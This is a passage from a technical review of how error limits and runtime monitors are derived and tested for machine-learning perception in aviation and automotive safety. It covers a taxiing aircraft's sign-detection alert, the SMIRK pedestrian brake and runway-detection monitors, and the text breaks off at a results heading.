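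Other researchers have also worked on combining testing with monitoring. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) defines a statistical bound on how often a monitor wrongly judges whether an input lies in a region that the developers have checked, but leaves deriving a combined guarantee to future work. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) estimates the uncertainty of each output instead of using a fixed rate for all of them. The estimate must hold at a stated confidence level, so an uncertainty of 100% means that the system has no information about whether a failure is present, not that a failure is certain. The paper notes that traditional safety standards have engineers estimate failure probabilities during design, not operation.

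*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes to certify a failure rate for a specified range of disturbances and let a monitor start a minimum-risk manoeuvre when conditions leave that range. It calculates the size of the test with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed average can lie from the true one. For rare failures, this inequality requires far more trials than the binomial bound. A target failure rate of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence would require about 1.15 million images without a miss, against about 4,600 with the binomial bound. For the paper's own example, a rate of 1 in a billion at 99% confidence, the inequality requires more than 10¹⁸ trials and the binomial bound about 4.6 billion. Neither number is realistic for road tests, which is one reason to divide a strict target among several components.

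ISO published the current edition of ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 and marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. In June, a working group began a technical report, which the German standards institute (DIN) lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. On 7 October, ISO registered two parts of a full international standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, that is to follow the specification. Part 1 will define terms and concepts. Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts can add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. Both parts are at the first stage after registration, so the 2024 edition remains the published guidance.

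## Deriving a per-image miss rate for an aircraft braking aid

Hawkins and Kläs and colleagues start from a tolerated number of missed stop signs without deriving it. Civil aviation has an established way to derive one. Regulators publish the highest probability they accept for each degree of harm, and engineers divide it among the parts of the aircraft. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, extends this method to a neural network that detects airport signs, and calculates the permitted probability of missing a sign in a single image.

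### A second pair of eyes for the pilot

No Entry signs mark places where a taxiing aircraft could enter a one-way taxiway from the wrong end or stray onto a road that crosses its path. Pai's braking aid detects these signs using a forward-facing video camera. It is adapted from the case study in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A neural network classifies each image by whether it shows a sign. A simple program then checks 12 successive results and confirms the sign if at least 6 of them are detections, in any order. After a confirmation, a controller sends an alert to the cockpit. The controller can also brake the aircraft, but Pai analyses only the alert.

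The pilot remains the main safeguard. Pilots look out for No Entry signs while taxiing and slow down as they approach one, so the alert matters mostly when the crew is distracted. The target for the network is therefore fairly lenient.

The number of images, 12, depends on the time available. Pai takes it from the earlier study without repeating the derivation, but it can be reproduced from the stated figures. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to start detecting a sign from 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds at full taxi speed, in which a camera taking 10 images per second records 12.

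### From flight hours to a single sign

In its guidance, the US Federal Aviation Administration classifies a failure condition as minor if it slightly reduces safety margins, slightly increases the crew's workload or causes passengers some discomfort. It allows such a condition an average probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. Dmitriev and colleagues classify both the loss and the malfunction of the proximity alert as minor.

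Engineers divide this probability with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event to its possible causes. If any one of several causes can produce the event, their probabilities add, provided they are small; if two independent causes must occur together, their probabilities multiply. The braking aid is a single channel, so a failure anywhere between the camera and the cockpit display can spoil the alert. The probabilities of all these failures therefore add, and their sum must stay within the total being divided.

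Pai's tree has a malfunction of the alert at the top. This can result from a malfunction of the cockpit warning system, random hardware failures, or a malfunction of the braking controller. The controller may malfunction because it received a wrong answer from the learned component, which in Pai's analysis consists of the network, the image preparation and the confirmation program.

An average flight lasts 4 hours, so the limit for the whole alert is 4 × 10⁻³ failures per flight. The earlier study allocates a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴, to missed signs. It assumes that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight, so the learned component's probability of failing to confirm each sign must be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states this target per taxi operation, which fits if the aircraft passes one sign on its way to the runway and one on its way back.

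Pai keeps these numbers but corrects the tree. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, as though a device had stopped working. But an alert can also fail to appear when every device is working and the network hasn't recognised the sign, and a tree that covers only equipment failures leaves this event out.

### Why aviation software has no failure rate

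Engineers normally leave software errors out of such a tree. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), states that aviation safety assessments do not quantify software reliability. Developers instead follow a process of specification, review and testing designed to find and correct errors. The process becomes more demanding as the possible harm increases, in steps called development assurance levels. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, and level D where its effects are minor.

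The level depends on what the aircraft does with the software's output. TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* compares three uses of a neural network that reads runway signs. A version that only announces signs to the pilot needs level D. One that also makes emergency stops, which the pilot can override, needs level C. One that supports taxiing without a pilot needs level A or B.

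Pai expects regulators to require both a level and a failure rate for learned components. As with the stop-sign detector, the rate reflects how often the network receives images that it gets wrong. The failure rate of any faulty program likewise depends on its inputs, but developers can correct a known fault in ordinary code, whereas a trained network is expected to get some new images wrong even if its developers made no mistake. The safety assessment therefore needs an estimate of how common these errors are.

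### Six detections out of twelve

The confirmation program fails to report a sign if the network misses it in 7 or more of the 12 images. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The probability of a failed confirmation is then

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

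C(12, i) is the number of ways i misses can be spread over 12 images. There are 792 ways to get exactly 7 misses. With p = 0.1, each has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, and together they contribute 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Cases with 8 or more misses add 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. The total of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ is a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The failure probability reaches the target when p is about 12.4%. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 10% per image, which leaves a margin. The same formula gives very different results if the program requires slightly more or fewer detections.

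| Detections needed for confirmation | Failed confirmations at a 10% miss rate | Highest miss rate per image that meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | about 17% |
| 6 of 12 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | about 12.4% |
| 7 of 12 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | about 8% |

Dmitriev and colleagues chose 5 of 12 and permitted a miss rate of 19%. They used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial well when events are rare, and acknowledged that the binomial would be more precise. Misses at a rate of 19% are not rare, and the binomial gives a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ for their values, twice the target.

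The permitted miss rate also depends on how many signs an aircraft meets. At a 10% miss rate, an aircraft that met 8 No Entry signs per flight instead of 2 would use up the whole 4 × 10⁻⁴ allowed per flight. An airline flying mostly between airports with many such signs would need a stricter requirement for the same network.

Pai also limits the share of misses within each group of 12 images to the expected share plus one standard deviation, or 0.187, which permits 2 misses but not 3. A network with a 10% chance of missing each image, independently of the others, would exceed this limit in about 11% of its encounters with signs. If the limit applied strictly to every encounter, it would therefore reject a network that comfortably meets the target, so it works better as a warning level.

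### 26,393 independent images

To allow for luck in the test of the network's miss rate, Pai calculates the size of the sample with Hoeffding's inequality, the general bound that *Bounding the Black Box* also uses:

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest tolerable difference between the measured and true miss rates, and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, which is half the distance between the required 10% and the limit of 12.4%. The formula then gives a sample size of 26,393 images. If the network misses no more than 10% of them, its true miss rate is at most 11.2%, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of error.

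Pai mentions the normal approximation to the binomial as a less demanding alternative, which would reduce the required sample size to about 8,000. The sample size is inversely proportional to ε², so halving ε would quadruple the original number to more than 105,000.

Since the samples have to be independent, the developers in effect need images from 26,393 different approaches to a sign. That is nearly enough to test the confirmation directly. To show with the same 99.9% confidence that it fails in at most 2 of 10,000 approaches, they would need about 34,500 approaches without a single failure. A system with a true failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ would pass this test only about 18% of the time, so a realistic plan would allow a few failures and use more approaches. But the result of a direct test would not depend on any assumption about how the 12 images are related.

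### When all twelve images show the same problem

Under the binomial formula, a network that misses 1 image in 10 gives a system that misses 1 sign in 20,000. A target 100 times stricter would lower the permitted miss rate per image only from 12.4% to about 6%. The system's gain in reliability over the network comes entirely from the assumption that the misses are independent.

Pai concedes that they are not. The images are successive views of one scene. Over the 12 images, an aircraft at full taxiing speed moves from 85 to about 68 metres from the sign, so the sign appears only a quarter larger in the last image than in the first. Snow on the sign, a low sun behind it or a smear on the lens will usually affect every image. The network has no memory of earlier images and gives similar outputs for similar images.

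Pai still defends the assumption that misses are independent, arguing that it is used only to set the requirements. To verify the system, developers must use real sequences of images and check all the requirements, including the original one that at most 2 signs in 10,000 go unconfirmed. Pai also argues that the resulting requirements are the minimum, because independent misses lie between two extremes, a network that is always right and one that is always wrong.

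The defence holds for the set of requirements as a whole, because the set includes the target, but not for the per-image miss rate, which has the same weakness as Hawkins's 95% requirement. If all the misses fall on one sign in 10, the network meets the 10% limit, but the system leaves 500 times the permitted number of signs unconfirmed.

Far less dependence is enough to break the target. The following two calculations are not Pai's. Assume first that in a fraction s of encounters all 12 images share one fate, so that the network either detects the sign in all of them or misses it in all of them, with a 10% chance of a miss. In the remaining encounters the images are independent. The probability of a failed confirmation is then

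0.1 × s + 0.00005 × (1 − s)

This exceeds the target of 0.0002 once s is greater than about 0.0015, meaning that the images are all detected or all missed together in more than about 1 in 670 encounters. If that happens in 1% of encounters, the system's failure rate is five times the target.

The second calculation assumes a milder dependence that affects every encounter. It treats the 12 images as 6 independent pairs, where the network misses both images in a pair or neither. The confirmation then fails when the network misses 4 or more pairs. With a 10% miss rate, this happens in 1.3 of 1,000 encounters, about six times the permitted rate. Successive images are probably more alike than this calculation assumes. The 10% figure is therefore useful for screening out poor networks, but only a test on whole approaches can show that the system meets its target.

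The same dependence limits the confirmation program as a safeguard. The program can compensate for scattered misses, for instance when a passing vehicle hides the sign for three images, but not for persistent ones, because its only evidence is the network's reports. It also doesn't raise an alarm when the evidence is mixed. Five detections out of 12 produce the same result as none, although five detections probably mean that a sign is there. A monitor built from the program could treat such intermediate counts as a warning that the network is unreliable in the present scene. Persistent misses would still need a different source of evidence. In Pai's system this is the pilot, whose view of the sign may be obscured by the same fog or glare.

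### What false confirmations would add

Pai's fault tree includes two errors of the learned component: failing to confirm a sign that is there and confirming one that is not. Pai allocates the entire 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the first, assuming that the surroundings contain nothing the network could mistake for a No Entry sign. Pai acknowledges that this assumption makes the requirements too optimistic, and leaves false detections to future work.

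Scattered false detections would rarely lead to a false confirmation. If the network wrongly reported a sign in 1% of images, independently from one image to the next, the probability of 6 false reports in a given group of 12 images would be about 10⁻⁹. Over ten minutes of taxiing, which produce 6,000 images, the probability of any false confirmation would be at most about 5 in a million.

Repeatedly mistaking the same object for a sign uses up more of the permitted error rate. A round red emblem on a parked vehicle might look like a No Entry sign in every image, and the program would then confirm it as one. If an aircraft passed such an object in 1 of 5,000 taxi operations, false confirmations alone would use up the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. Requiring 5 detections instead of 6 would make the system more tolerant of misses but would also make false confirmations more likely.

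Reserving even part of the budget for these errors makes the test require many more images. With half of it set aside, the highest acceptable miss rate per image falls from 12.4% to 11.1%. The required 10% would still be below the limit, but the margin shrinks by more than half, so under Pai's formula the test needs about 120,000 independent images instead of 26,393.

A false alarm is mostly a nuisance to a pilot who can see that the way is clear. It would be more serious if the system braked by itself, which is one reason the figures for the alert cannot be applied unchanged to the emergency brake.

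### EASA's guidance on metrics and monitoring

In its concept paper, EASA asks for the kind of connection that Pai calculates. When a safety assessment is quantitative, a learned component's performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. Applicants should add margins for the difference between performance on the training data and on new data. If the margins are too large to be workable, applicants can constrain the training further or change the system's architecture.

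In the paper's procedure, applicants first list the ways the component can fail, choose metrics and translate them into failure probabilities. They then analyse how any processing after the model, such as the 6-of-12 rule in Pai's example, changes those probabilities. EASA expects such processing usually to improve the result. Applicants also look for regions of the operational design domain where errors accumulate, and respond with design changes or operating limits. For the braking aid, they might find that most misses occur against a low sun and therefore in long runs. EASA also notes that the estimated errors are averages and that applicants should account for this.

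The guidance gives no formula for deriving a miss rate from a safety objective, and Pai wrote the paper partly to fill this gap. EASA describes the link between probabilities in machine learning and safety analysis as challenging and needing further investigation. For now, it intends to accept learned components only at assurance level C or below. A braking aid that alerts the pilot would qualify, as would one that makes emergency stops under a pilot's supervision, but the version for aircraft without a pilot would not.

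EASA expects the system in operation to detect inputs from outside the operational design domain and to keep the aircraft safe when they occur. It considers detection fairly simple for a few measured values but much harder for images, for which it suggests an out-of-distribution detector as one option. If a design relies on duplicate components, applicants should check that the components' errors are uncorrelated.

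The 2024 edition is non-binding guidance for applicants. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third edition of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The proposed edition adds further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and systems that operate with little or no human supervision. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for individual areas of aviation.

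Under the concept paper, applicants should plan for monitoring after approval by deciding in advance which data to record in service and setting target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that show whether the design's assumptions still hold. They can then repeat the original safety analysis with the recorded data. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) likewise suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment. Pai's derivation needs such checks because it treats the miss rate as constant, and the rate will change if airports, signs or weather change.

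For the braking aid, the most informative record would be the number of detections in each group of 12 images. If misses were independent and occurred in 10% of images, then in about 1 of 230 encounters the network would miss the sign in 5 or 6 of the 12 images and the program would still confirm it. A much higher share in service would show that misses cluster or that the network misses more than 10% of images, and this could become clear before the system fails to confirm any sign. Signs that the network misses in all 12 images do not appear in this record. To find them, the operator would have to compare the aircraft's route with a map of the airport's signs or have people review the video.

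## Setting and revising the requirements of a pedestrian emergency brake

Pai derived a permitted miss rate from a target for the whole aircraft, but the developers of SMIRK, an experimental emergency brake for cars, took most of their error limits from earlier publications. They then tested whether a trained detector could meet those limits. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports the requirements, settings and test counts in enough detail for a reader to check them.

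The Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering companies built SMIRK as open software for a driving simulator. It is meant to stop a car before it hits a pedestrian on a country road. The developers chose an easy operational design domain: a single-lane road through open fields in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The driver does everything else and can always brake.

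### From radar to brakes

When the radar detects an object ahead, a program calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep moving as they are. If this time is less than 4 seconds, the program passes the latest camera image to the learned function, a small version of the object detector YOLOv5. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a monitor examines the same image. Simple rules then check whether the result is physically plausible, for instance that the pedestrian is not flying. If neither the monitor nor the rules reject the detection, the car brakes with full force.

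The monitor is an autoencoder that the developers trained on the same images as the detector. It compresses the part of the image that contains the detected object by about 97%, reconstructs it and averages the squared differences between the original and the reconstruction. If this average exceeds 0.004, the monitor rejects the detection and the car doesn't brake. SMIRK then ignores the object in all later images.

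At first the developers gave the monitor the whole image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object on the road hardly affected the average error because most of the image was background. They then tried three ways of cutting out the object, the best of which stretched it to the average proportions of a pedestrian.

The monitor examines an image only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so its coverage of missed pedestrians is zero. It can only reduce false detections, and each of its false alarms turns a correct detection into a miss. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an earlier plan in which the monitor instead guarded against missed pedestrians and asked the driver to take over when an image looked unusual.

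The later hazard analysis supports the new purpose. If the system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, but the driver can still brake. Emergency braking for no reason, which the developers call ghost braking, can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

### Where the limits came from

At vehicle level, SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers divided this into two requirements. The system must recognise every pedestrian whose time to collision is under 4 seconds, and it must reject false detections caused by input unlike the training data. Neither requirement includes a tolerated failure rate.

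For the rest of the work they followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a process from the University of York. It has six stages:

1. define which safety requirements of the vehicle the learned component has to fulfil;
2. turn them into requirements for the component;
3. specify and check the data;
4. train the model and test it internally;
5. verify it on data that had no influence on training;
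6. test it within the complete system.

The AMLAS stages produce 34 pieces of evidence, which together support a safety case. But AMLAS starts after the vehicle's safety analysis, and the SMIRK safety case assumes that this analysis assigned the right requirements to the detector. The tolerated failure rate must therefore come from outside the process, as it must with ISO/PAS 8800.

Braking calculations support two of SMIRK's numbers, the 4-second limit and the rate of 10 images per second. The limit comes from an earlier pedestrian-detection system, and the developers confirmed it by calculating braking distances at several speeds. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of the requirements. If it brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 27 metres to stop, which leaves 51 metres for the camera to take 26 images at the required rate. The developers chose this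 rate because a faster one would hardly shorten the total stopping distance.

The error limits have no such derivation. The detector must find pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%, an example value from the AMLAS guidance. It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and make at most one false detection per 1,000 images. Earlier work on monitors by Henriksson, Berger, Borg and others inspired both of these limits. Two more are adapted from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). In 99% of sequences of five successive images, the detector may miss a pedestrian at most once, and it must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position.

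Engineers from the participating organisations then reviewed the requirements. As a result, the developers added a requirement that the detector must find pedestrians regardless of their size and appearance, which later proved the hardest one for the monitor. Such a review can find omissions, but it cannot show that a 7% miss rate is safe.

### Settings tuned during development

An earlier preprint of *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* contains the same numerical limits, so the developers did not relax them between the two versions. Instead, they used development data to adjust three component settings.

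The detector gives each detection a confidence score, and SMIRK ignores detections that score below a threshold. The developers set this threshold to 0.448, which kept false detections within the limit on 27,843 images held back from training.

The monitor's threshold was set to roughly the value at which it rejected as many samples as there were non-pedestrian objects in the held-back images. These objects were cylinders, and they appeared in only 0.23% of the development images, a percentage determined by the scripts that generated the data. The threshold therefore does not reflect how often a car meets such objects on a road, or whether a missed pedestrian does more harm than ghost braking.

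The developers revised the third setting after they found that the reconstruction errors of cylinders and pedestrians overlapped at close range. The overlap probably arose because the training data contained few close-up images. They compared the results for all distances with those beyond 10, 20 and 30 metres. The errors of the two groups were best separated beyond 30 metres, but a monitor limited to that range could not have prevented ghost braking for anything nearer, so the developers switched the monitor off only within 10 metres.

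### Tests on unfamiliar figures

The simulator's catalogue contains eight human figures, and the developers generated 616 scenarios with each, varying walking speed, direction and distance. Five basic shapes represented objects for which the car should not brake. The developers trained the detector and monitor on three of the human figures and the cylinder, and used two other figures, along with cones and spheres, for internal tests. They reserved the remaining figures (a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker) for the final verification, together with cubes and pyramids. Infotiv, a company that had taken no part in developing the model, led this verification on 208,884 images.

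| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the detector's performance, because the total includes images without a pedestrian. In images with a pedestrian, the detector was right 99.9% of the time on its own and 98.0% of the time with the monitor. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, far below the limit.

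Without the monitor, the detector met every limit except the one for false detections. The monitor reduced false detections from 330 to 23 and rejected every cube and pyramid. Most of the remaining 23 were distant children around whom the detector had drawn a badly fitting box, so braking for them would have been correct.

The rate of 0.21% understates the detector's weakness because very few test images showed a basic shape. Subtracting the results for men, women and children from the totals leaves 1,000 images of cubes and pyramids at all distances, with 456 false detections. The detector had seen only cylinders during training, and the confidence threshold chosen using cylinders did not work for the other shapes. On the road, the radar would trigger the detector only when an object was on a collision course, so the share of objects that are not pedestrians could be much larger than in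 the test. The monitor fully compensated for this weakness, at least for the shapes tested.

The trade-off was a rise in misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The system still passed because the 7% limit was loose enough to allow this almost eighteenfold increase.

### The rejected construction worker

The monitor raised false alarms on 2,762 correct detections. Of these detections, 2,546 showed an adult man, 203 the child and 13 the woman. The only man in the verification data was the construction worker.

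The monitor rejected a road worker whom the detector had recognised. In a narrow sense it worked as designed, since nobody in its training data was dressed for road work, but road workers belong to SMIRK's operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues warn that unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe. This is a serious example, because rejecting the input made the system less safe.

Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found that the system missed only 0.81% of them within 50 metres. The system would have failed the same check for the construction worker. The published counts imply that it missed this figure at least 2,591 times within 50 metres, in about 30,650 images. This miss rate of about 8.5% exceeds the 7% limit, although the system is required to detect pedestrians regardless of appearance.

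Another problem is that, with the monitor, 2.3% of the five-image sequences contained more than one miss, although the written requirement on successive misses permits only 1%. The detector alone would have met the 1% limit. Borg and colleagues report the requirement as met because their test used a limit of 3%, and they do not explain the difference.

The misses also cluster. If they had been independent, about 560 sequences would have contained more than one. The test found 3,499.

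In a moving car, the rule of permanent rejection makes the clustering worse. When the detector misses a pedestrian, it can still detect them a tenth of a second later, but a false alarm by the monitor is final, so a single one before braking starts can cancel the emergency stop. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. A car closing in at more than 45 km/h would normally start braking farther away than that, because a car at 45 km/h covers 50 metres in 4 seconds. At lower speeds, or when someone steps into the road late, the monitor first checks the pedestrian within the range where it rejected the construction worker.

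### Braking in the simulator

The developers also tested the complete system in closed loop, so braking changed what the camera and radar recorded next. They divided variables such as speed, distance and the pedestrian's appearance into ranges, which gave 2,430 combinations. From these they selected 25 scenarios that together contain every pair of ranges. They selected 13 scenarios with basic shapes in the same way, then repeated the tests with random changes of up to 10%.

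SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a basic shape. Processing an image took at most 52 milliseconds, about half the time available. The car avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 scenarios. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact.

In the other collision, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit the pedestrian at almost that speed. The short distance does not fully explain this, because immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have slowed the car to about 6 metres per second. Either the brakes responded late or something else in the simulation stopped them from working, and the published results do not show which.

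These tests are too few to show that the failure rate is low. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of real encounters, which they are not, 25 successes would be compatible with a failure to brake in up to 11% of encounters at 95% confidence. For ghost braking, 13 successes would be compatible with a rate as high as about 21%. The construction worker appeared in only four scenarios. If the monitored detector failed in 8.5% of such encounters, it would still have about a 70% chance of passing all four tests.

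### When a requirement may follow performance

Developers have good reasons to adjust a requirement to match what a detector achieves. Nobody can calculate in advance how well a network will recognise pedestrians, so the first limits are partly guesses. If no available detector meets a limit, insisting on it does not make the car safer, and the developers may do better to accept the measured error rate and add another safeguard. ISO/PAS 8800 provides for such revisions. They carry a risk, however, because developers who can change a limit after seeing the results can make any detector pass.

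Such a revision is legitimate only if the vehicle still meets its overall target with the new number. Suppose a car is allowed to hit a pedestrian in at most 1 of 10,000 dangerous encounters, and the driver fails to brake in time in 1% of them. If the two failures are independent, the automatic brake can fail in up to 1% of encounters. Raising that limit to 3% would triple the permitted collision rate, so the developers would have to compensate elsewhere, perhaps by lowering the car's top speed.

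SMIRK's developers could not make this calculation because their vehicle-level requirement has no tolerated rate and their detector limits apply to images or short sequences, not encounters. The safety case does not show that a 3% limit for successive misses is harmless, though it may be. Until someone shows that it is, the fair conclusion is that the monitored detector failed the written requirement.

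The developers must also confirm the new limit on data they did not use for tuning. SMIRK is a good example. Its designers chose the thresholds on development data, reserved new pedestrian figures for verification and had another company do the verification. This strict separation allowed the test to reveal the construction-worker problem. With a random split, images of the worker would have been in the training data too, and the monitor would probably have accepted the figure.

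Borg and colleagues state that they validated the 93% limit first in a feasibility study and later in the system tests. The system tests are also their evidence that SMIRK is safe, so these tests can't independently confirm that the limit was strict enough.

The next revision would be harder. Training the monitor on the construction worker would probably remove most of its false alarms, but the developers could then no longer use the worker to test how the monitor treats an unfamiliar person. They have already used all eight figures in the catalogue, so they would need new ones for a fair test. If they raised the monitor's threshold instead, they would also need new shapes to check that it still rejects objects it has never encountered.

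### Limits and later use

Borg and colleagues claim safety only for the learned component, in the simulator and within the narrow domain. They consider the lack of variety among non-pedestrian objects a particular weakness of simulated data, since a scene contains only scripted objects. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all basic shapes share a simpler one, so more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests. For a real car, Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to remain largely valid, but the data and the tests of the complete system would have to change most.

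In its public *SMIRK* repository, RISE warns against any use of the software in real vehicles. It also assumes that the rest of the car's development complies with ISO 26262.

Other researchers have since extended the SMIRK images from single pedestrians to groups that merge or split while crossing, to classify these scenes for robotaxis. An emergency brake for such scenes would need a different rejection rule, because SMIRK can ignore an object permanently only because each of its scenes contains a single object. With several people on the road, the system would have to track each of them, or a false alarm about one person could stop the car from braking for another.

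## Three monitors in series for runway detection

SMIRK's monitor rejected a construction worker whom the detector had recognised, because it checked only how familiar the image looked. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such mistakes are in an experiment with landing aircraft. The researchers placed three monitors around one runway detector that check the aircraft's position and attitude, some general properties of the image, and the detector's internal activations. They scored every combination of monitors by safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

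The detector is YOLOv5-n, a compact member of the network family that SMIRK also uses. It draws a box around the runway in a camera image, which later stages of a landing system would use to find the runway's corners and calculate the aircraft's position. The images come from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset made largely with Google Earth Studio, which renders views of real places from satellite and aerial pictures.

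### What each monitor checks

The domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits. The aircraft must be between about 150 metres and 5.6 kilometres from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centreline direction. Roll and yaw may be up to 10 degrees either way, and pitch must be between −8 and 0 degrees. These limits describe a cone in front of the runway. Satellite positioning and motion sensors could supply the values in flight, so this monitor needs no machine learning, and engineers can verify its rules like those of any other program.

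The operational design domain also requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and no second runway for which the aircraft is in a suitable position. The monitor checks none of these conditions, because LARD has no weather records. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) lie inside the cone, and Dario and colleagues trained the detector on these alone. They assigned whole runways to either training or validation, because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would make the validation too easy. That left 6,410 training images of 22 runways.

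The image-statistics monitor calculates four numbers for each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. For each number, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to its distribution in the training images and marked off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four numbers falls in a marked-off range. It does not identify what the image shows, so it would give the same result for a runway and a car park if their four numbers matched.

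The activation monitor checks the values in the detector's last layer before the output. For every correct detection on the training images, the researchers recorded these values as a point in a space with one dimension per value. They divided the points into groups and enclosed each group in a box bounded by its minimum and maximum in every dimension. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection whose point lies outside all the boxes. The method comes from the research group that published *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

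Checking a point against a box's minima and maxima is fast, but the box also includes combinations of values that never occurred in training. If two values always rise and fall together in the training data, a point with one high and one low value can lie inside the box and still be abnormal. Cheng and colleagues describe this problem and a remedy, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average while accounting for such correlations. Using several small boxes instead of one large one also reduces the problem.

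The domain and image-statistics monitors check each image before the detector runs, and the activation monitor checks the result. An output reaches the rest of the system only if all three monitors accept it.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Only the activation monitor checks for signs that the detector is wrong, while the other two check for conditions in which it might be. Guérin and colleagues made this distinction precise by defining a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct. A perfect monitor would reject exactly the inputs outside that set. The scope is specific to one network and changes when the network is retrained, whereas the set of familiar inputs depends only on the data.

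The two sets differ because a network can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also unclear. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a collection of small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. These accuracies don't determine at which step the images become unfamiliar, but the classifier's answers can be checked against labels.

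To measure how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three collections of familiar images with nine sets of unusual ones and tested two networks on each pair, for a total of 54 scenarios. The unusual sets contained new kinds of object, altered images, or images manipulated to deceive the network. They then simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs by using the test labels to identify them. Even this ideal monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios. It did best on new kinds of object, which the network always gets wrong because it has no correct label to choose. On altered and manipulated images, it missed more errors and rejected many correct answers.

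These tests overstate the share of errors that an ideal monitor would catch in operation, because they contain a much higher proportion of unusual images than most systems encounter. Suppose a classifier errs on 6% of familiar images and on every image of a new kind of object. In a test with 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images of new kinds of object, a perfect detector of unusual inputs catches 1,000 of the 1,060 errors, or 94%. If only 10 of every 1,000 images in operation show new kinds of object, the classifier makes about 59 errors on familiar images and 10 on new ones, and the same detector catches 10 of 69, or 14%.

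Of the six monitors in the study, the one that draws boxes around activations caught the largest share of errors, but it was not notably better than the others at finding unusual inputs. Guérin and colleagues improved it slightly by leaving out training images that the network had misclassified. One dataset had only 127 such images out of 50,000, but they tended to be outliers, and a single outlier can greatly enlarge a box. Leaving them out raised the monitor's average coverage from 75% to 77%, while the share of justified alarms stayed at about 68%. Dario and colleagues adopted this method, so they built their boxes from correct detections only.

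### Results on 2,212 images

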